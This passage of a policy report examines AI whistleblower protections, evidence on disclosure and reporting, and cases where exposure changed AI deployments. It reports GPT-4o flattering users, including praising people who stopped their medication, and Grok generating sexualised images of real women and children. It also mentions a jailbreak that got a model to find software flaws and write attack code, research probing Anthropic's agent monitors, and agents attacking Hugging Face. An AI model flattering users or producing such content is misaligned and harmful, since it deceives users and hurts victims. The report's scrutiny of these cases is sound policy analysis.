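| California's SB 53 | A danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities | In force since 1 January |
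| The EU's AI Act and whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act | The company, public authorities or, in limited circumstances, the public | The directive has covered the AI Act since 2 August |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | A "substantial and specific" danger, a breach of federal law or a security lapse | The company, regulators or Congress | Not enacted |

SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its threshold for catastrophic risk, described earlier, is also so high that an employee's exact prediction of what happened to Hugging Face might not have met it.

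But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A covered employee can now report a company for ignoring its own framework, without having to show that anyone might die.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach that people can report. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current employees, and it requires an employer to prove that a dismissal was not punishment for a report. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but may not be able to use European law against an American employer.

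The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass people for protected disclosures. It would cover contractors and former employees, who would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

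AIWI wants the federal bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. As drafted, the bill would not protect an employee who did what Coxon did but wanted to keep their job. AIWI also wants courts to be able to intervene once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, since an employee who has to win the case first may go without pay for a long time.

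Legal protection for whistleblowers has support from people who oppose most AI regulation. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the sponsor of the House version of the bill also led an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. They may support it because the bill would not stop a company from releasing anything.

Retaliation may be hard to prove even for someone the law covers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

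Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected employees of listed American companies who report fraud, but the results have been discouraging. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the law's first three years and found that only 3.6% of employees who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage. Some of the others surely had weak claims, and some settled, but the figure would not have reassured an employee deciding whether to speak out.

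### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what happened to people in other fields who spoke out. Their 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case and recorded 58 facts about it. The table gives ranges where they could not find the answer for every case.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
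|---|---|
| The whistleblower had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The final report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The organisation unjustly fired the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| Speaking out harmed the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |

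Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. The sample includes only well-known successes, so it probably understates how many whistleblowers stay anonymous, because a named person makes a better news story. The pattern of reports moving outside the organisation is more reliable, since research without this bias also found it.

Apart from what colleagues would think, whistleblowers had two main worries about reporting. In the cases where Beri and Baker could tell, 13 of 18 had feared retaliation, and 12 of 17 had doubted that anyone would act on the report. A law against retaliation addresses only the first worry. All of these people eventually spoke up, so the study cannot show which worry stops more people from reporting.

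Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. The office should pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and fines should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should ban retaliation, and people who face threats of violence should get witness protection. The office should accept anonymous reports, guard its computers against anyone trying to identify the sources, and have enough staff and money to process the reports. The remaining recommendations concern publicity, trust and advice for people who are unsure whether to report.

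The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. At those rates, a company would have to pay a fine of $6.7 million to $20 million for the whistleblower to receive $2 million, about what Kokotajlo risked. SB 53 offers no reward and caps fines at $1 million per violation. If it did pay 30%, the whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation.

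New York's City Council is considering a programme that would give whistleblowers part of the fines on AI companies that break the law. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such bounties, combined with private lawsuits and other penalties, would create substantial legal risk for businesses. Rewards may also attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as the office that receives them rarely acts on them. If it acted on them often, companies would expect to be fined even when they obeyed the law, and so would have no reason to obey it.

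### Do more reports mean less misconduct?

Finance has the best evidence, because American regulators have protected and paid whistleblowers there for years. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. The share exposed by employees did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection in 2002, although the study covers only a short period after that. This suggests that offering whistleblowers money leads to more reports than protection alone.

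Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied whether whistleblower programmes prevent fraud. In 2011 the SEC began offering whistleblowers rewards and protection under the Dodd-Frank Act. Some companies already faced a similar threat because state whistleblower laws covered pension funds that owned their shares. Using these companies as a comparison group, Berger and Lee estimated that the SEC programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies that had not faced such a threat before. The comparison is a good one, but the estimate combines the effects of protection, rewards and the SEC's power to punish.

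For reports that stay inside a company, the main evidence comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). They obtained more than a million reports made by employees of American listed companies through systems run by one provider, NAVEX Global. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years, so a large number of reports does not necessarily mean that a company is in trouble.

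Responsive managers could explain this correlation. Employees report more when they think managers will listen, and managers who listen also fix problems before anyone sues. A law that doubled reports at a company whose managers ignore them might not reduce lawsuits.

Regulators can also receive more reports than they can use. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year, including more than 14,000 from two people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort through them all. The SEC gave awards to 47 people that year, but more reports than that may have been useful, since awards often come years after the report and only in cases with penalties above $1 million.

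### What a report can set in motion

The launch rule given earlier shows when protection could change a company's decision. Let q be the chance that someone reports a dangerous launch to a regulator who can prove the case, and F the fine that would follow. Leaving reputation aside, the company's expected cost from exposure is

R = q·F

In the earlier example, the company would wait only if R exceeded $33 million. Suppose F is $100 million. If better protection raises q from 20% to 40%, R rises from $20 million to $40 million, and the company waits instead of launching.

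If the launch is legal, however, the penalty F is zero, and the number of people who report it makes no difference. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, which would be too little to change the decision even if someone were certain to report the launch. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, and a 6% chance of paying it would be enough to change the decision.

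Legal protection for whistleblowers works best when someone outside the company has the power to act but lacks the facts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists it among the tools for increasing transparency. Insiders may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test, and protection makes it less risky for them to say so.

OpenAI's executives already had the facts, or at least a clear warning, when two employees e-mailed them about monitoring. Protecting those employees from dismissal would not have changed the executives' answer. It might have helped the employees go to California's attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53, but the act does not require a company to get approval before it tests or releases a model. The European Commission has more power, since it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a developer that refuses.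 But the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype.

Legal protection also does little to change outcomes when the danger is already public. Coxon's warning reached more than 100 million people, and Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with it. A stronger whistleblower law could have made it safer for him to speak while keeping his job, but it would not have given anyone who heard him the authority to stop a model.

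## What was different when exposure did change a deployment?

The people who saw Coxon's resignation could worry, complain or cancel a subscription, but few could do much else. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that publishing information often fails for this kind of reason. They compared 18 disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to reports of toxic pollution, and found that the successful ones depend on people noticing the information, understanding it, getting it in time for a choice it affects, and then choosing differently. The organisation that disclosed the information then has to notice the change and decide that reducing the danger is worthwhile.

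Since 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a letter grade for hygiene. Diners see it while deciding where to eat, and a restaurant's owner can tell when a C drives customers away. Early researchers credited the grades with better inspection scores and about a fifth fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the illness data and found that a salmonella outbreak had distorted the earlier comparison. They found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Even when an organisation responds to disclosure, it may improve its measured performance more than the outcomes people care about.

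People harmed by AI often can't put pressure on the company responsible by leaving, because they aren't its customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere.

### Mine injuries and software patches

Two studies from outside AI measured how much disclosure changed an organisation's behaviour. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied American mines. The federal mine-safety agency already published each mine's violations, but from 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act also required SEC-registered companies to include these records in their financial reports, which made investors much more likely to see them.

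Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. Injuries in the first group fell by 13% and safety citations by 11%, relative to the second. These improvements came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

The law followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine, and the explosion alone may have made other listed companies more careful. The researchers tested for such explanations and still attributed the improvement to the wider circulation of the records. Companies could also have underreported injuries, but citations, which government inspectors issue, fell too.

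Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly software companies fixed security flaws. They used records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that told companies about flaws privately and normally published them 45 days later. Once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, a company with a steady 1.4% chance of releasing a patch each day would typically take about 50 days. At two and a half times that rate, it would take about 20.

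The estimate may exaggerate how much publication speeds up patching, because people do not publish flaws at random and may give up waiting just when a patch is nearly ready. But it also leaves out the effect of CERT's deadline before it arrived, when companies that knew it was coming had a reason to hurry. Publication also alerts attackers to the flaw, so a faster patch does not always make users safer.

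In both studies, someone could act on the information, and the organisation could respond without giving up its business. Nobody had to close a mine or withdraw a program. The results therefore better support the idea that exposure leads to repairs, like those after the Gender Shades audit, than that it stops deployments.

The method used for mines may also work badly for many AI harms. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2% of incidents that harmed society, such as by damaging the news or democratic processes. Investors care about harms that will cost the company money, and nobody may be able to make it pay for damage spread across a country. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could change this by holding companies to account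 for such harms.

### Two quick reversals

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised absurd business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that weekend and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI said in May that some of its expert testers had thought before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision. It had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with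 them.

The public complaint contained much the same information as the testers' warning. But it came from many customers, with screenshots anyone could understand, and by then the metrics no longer contradicted it. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily because it still had the old version. In the launch rule given earlier, this means that C, what OpenAI would lose by holding back, was close to zero.

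But customers do not always push a company towards safety. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people missed its warmth.

xAI's chatbot Grok caused a more serious scandal. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the results as replies, so the victims and everyone else could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

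On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service. On 14 January California's attorney general also announced an investigation, and the same day X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people so that they appear in revealing clothes.

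According to AIWI, xAI had not acted on similar concerns from its own safety team. Unlike the team, governments could threaten the company with large fines and the loss of whole countries as markets. The remedy affected one feature, so xAI could meet most of the governments' demands and keep the product. The remedy was incomplete, and Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make such images weeks later.

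### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, lasted for years despite much more criticism. It used a simple automated calculation rather than AI in the modern sense. From 2016 the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

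Averaging gives the wrong result for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government expected people in this position to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old.

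People who received these demands could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Carney made several similar rulings that year, and other members reached the same conclusion. Decisions at this first level were private and settled only the individual case. If the government had appealed, the tribunal's upper level would have heard the case and published its decision. The government did not appeal. It accepted each ruling for the person who had complained and kept sending the same demands to others.

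This was financially attractive. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 such debts of A$2,000 each, and ten people appeal and win. If the agency accepts those rulings, it loses A$20,000 and keeps its claim to the other A$1.98 million. If it appeals and loses in public, its claim to all A$2 million is in doubt. An agency that cares only about the money will therefore accept each defeat quietly, even if it expects to lose every time.

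Newspapers, campaigners and a Senate inquiry had publicly criticised the scheme since early 2017. The national ombudsman also investigated, and the government improved its letters and gave people more help to respond, but the averaging continued. Critics could not easily point to an official finding that the method was unlawful, because only scattered individuals and the government itself had such findings.

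A court case brought by Deanna Amato, a public servant from Melbourne, changed this. With help from Victoria Legal Aid, she challenged a debt of about A$3,000. When another person had sued earlier, the government cancelled the debt, so the court did not need to rule on it. In Amato's case the government gave in. It stopped relying on averages alone on 19 November 2019, and eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that her debt was not valid. The government eventually abandoned or repaid about A$1.8 billion in debts claimed from more than 400,000 people.

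Many AI companies settle complaints privately. If an auditor or regulator tells a company about a flaw in confidence, the company can compensate the person who complained and leave the system alone. This is much harder to do if the body that makes the finding has to publish it and the finding applies to everyone in the same position.

### A letter from the Commerce Department

American officials had a much more direct way to change a deployment in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company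 had to switch both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Amazon's researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack.

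The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested the attack on eight other models, including an older and much smaller one of its own, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence.

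Officials used export control law, which was written for other purposes. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

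It is unclear how far the rules reach. They cover a model's *weights*, the numbers that would let someone else run a copy, but ordinary users never receive those. They may also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Using a model over the internet is less likely to count as an export, since the rules have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from helping to fix the safeguards.

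Anthropic complied within hours. It then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. On the scale used earlier, this was a withdrawal of less than three weeks followed by a patch. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

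### Power, cost and visibility

The four cases differ in who had power over the decision, how much the remedy cost and how easily outsiders could see the harm.

| Case | Who had power over the decision | Cost of the remedy | How visible the harm was | Time to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI, with customers complaining | Very low, because the old version was ready | High: users saw it in their own chats | Three days after release |
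| Grok's image editing | xAI, with governments threatening fines and bans | Moderate: part of one feature | Very high: Grok posted the pictures publicly | About two weeks after the outcry began |
| Robodebt | The government that ran it, until a case reached the Federal Court | Very high: lost savings, then refunds | High, but the rulings against it were private | 32 months after Carney's first ruling |
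| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | High: Anthropic's two most powerful models | Very low: no known victim | Hours after the order |

Robodebt and the Commerce Department's order are the most useful cases to compare because the remedy was expensive in both. Robodebt survived for years despite its many visible victims, whereas Fable 5 was gone the same evening, even though nobody had identified a victim of its jailbreak. Anthropic disagreed with the order, which shows that the government did not need to persuade it. An outsider with the power to force a change, and the will to use it, can succeed even when the remedy is expensive and few people can see the harm.

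Visibility seems to matter more when the organisation itself decides. In the OpenAI and xAI cases, the public could see exactly what had gone wrong, and each company could fix the problem without withdrawing the rest of the product. A company can also choose to give up something larger, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although that came after a public breach.

Four cases chosen because they differ can't show which factor matters most. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and reached a compatible list of factors, including whether the public knew about the system, how visible the criticism was, what regulation applied, and how and to whom the owner marketed the system. They could study only public sources, and suspected that shareholders or financial forecasts had influenced some decisions without anyone saying so.

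### What the bills before Congress would add

A US regulator trying to stop a dangerous model in December 2026 would still have to rely on laws like the export rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would change this, though none has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

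| Proposal | Who would test the models | What could stop a release | Missing condition it would mainly supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seemed unacceptably dangerous | Inside knowledge, joined to the power to act on it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The lack of an approval, which every advanced model would need | An outside decision before release |
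| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | Outside evidence, with a power to block in reserve |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without permission. At present, a company can launch while people are still arguing about a warning, much as Google signed its Pentagon contract while a proposal was under review. Under a licence requirement, the unresolved warning would delay the launch, giving the company a reason to answer it quickly. But a slow or overcautious regulator would also hold back useful models.

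Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would give the government evidence that did not come from the developer, but a company that disputed a block could ask which standard it had failed to meet.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government staff test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because outsiders know little about how companies use their most capable models, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but does not specify what they should reveal about the models involved. Charnock and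 colleagues want companies to report, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a person reviews.

Evaluators with inside access can find problems that a written summary would miss. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But even the SAFE AI Act might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Evaluators who waited for the tests to finish would have been too late, so they would also need some say over how companies run tests.

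The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would raise s, the share of the loss the company bears. In the earlier launch example, the company would wait once s passed about 29%. But liability can't make a company pay more than it is worth, so the power to block matters most for the largest dangers.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the race between companies. The regulator could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into new models. If the same limits applied to every American competitor, a company could slow down without losing its place to any of them, though it might still fear Chinese projects.

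The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The Hugging Face breach, Astra's release and the cancellation of its successor all took place within three months. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the other two proposals have none.

The White House has moved faster on outside safety audits, a narrower measure. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The audits could produce better evidence, but as with Robodebt, their effect will depend on whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

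### Blocking a model for other reasons

Officials who can stop a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute notes that Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in court when the export order arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

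None of this proves the motive was political. Amazon had reported a real weakness, and officials who believed Sacks's account had a reason to act quickly. The government also lifted the order once Anthropic had built the new filter, which it would have had less reason to do if it only wanted to harm the company. But outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment, because they had neither the evidence nor a standard to judge it by. According to Just Security, the government does not publish "is informed" letters, and Anthropic said its letter gave no specific details of the danger.

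The order also contradicted the government's stated policy. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had just issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. That executive order set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models, but the framework was still not public in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may now do what officials ask without an order, and the public might never learn what they asked for.

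Officials could also leave a dangerous model alone because its developer is an ally or a donor. A law that only made it harder to block models would not help with that.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, with protections against political favouritism. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a policy researcher quoted by Gizmodo, argued that export law does not give the government a general power to ban unsafe products, and that the government should work with Congress on laws for dangerous models. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise both due process and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

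The June order suggests what this would require in practice. The regulator would publish the standard beforehand and state which part of it a model had failed. It would run the same test on competing models, which would quickly show whether one company was getting special treatment. If publishing the details would help attackers, a judge and an independent tester could see them in private. Emergency orders could expire after 14 days unless a court extended them. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order in court four days before it lifted the controls.
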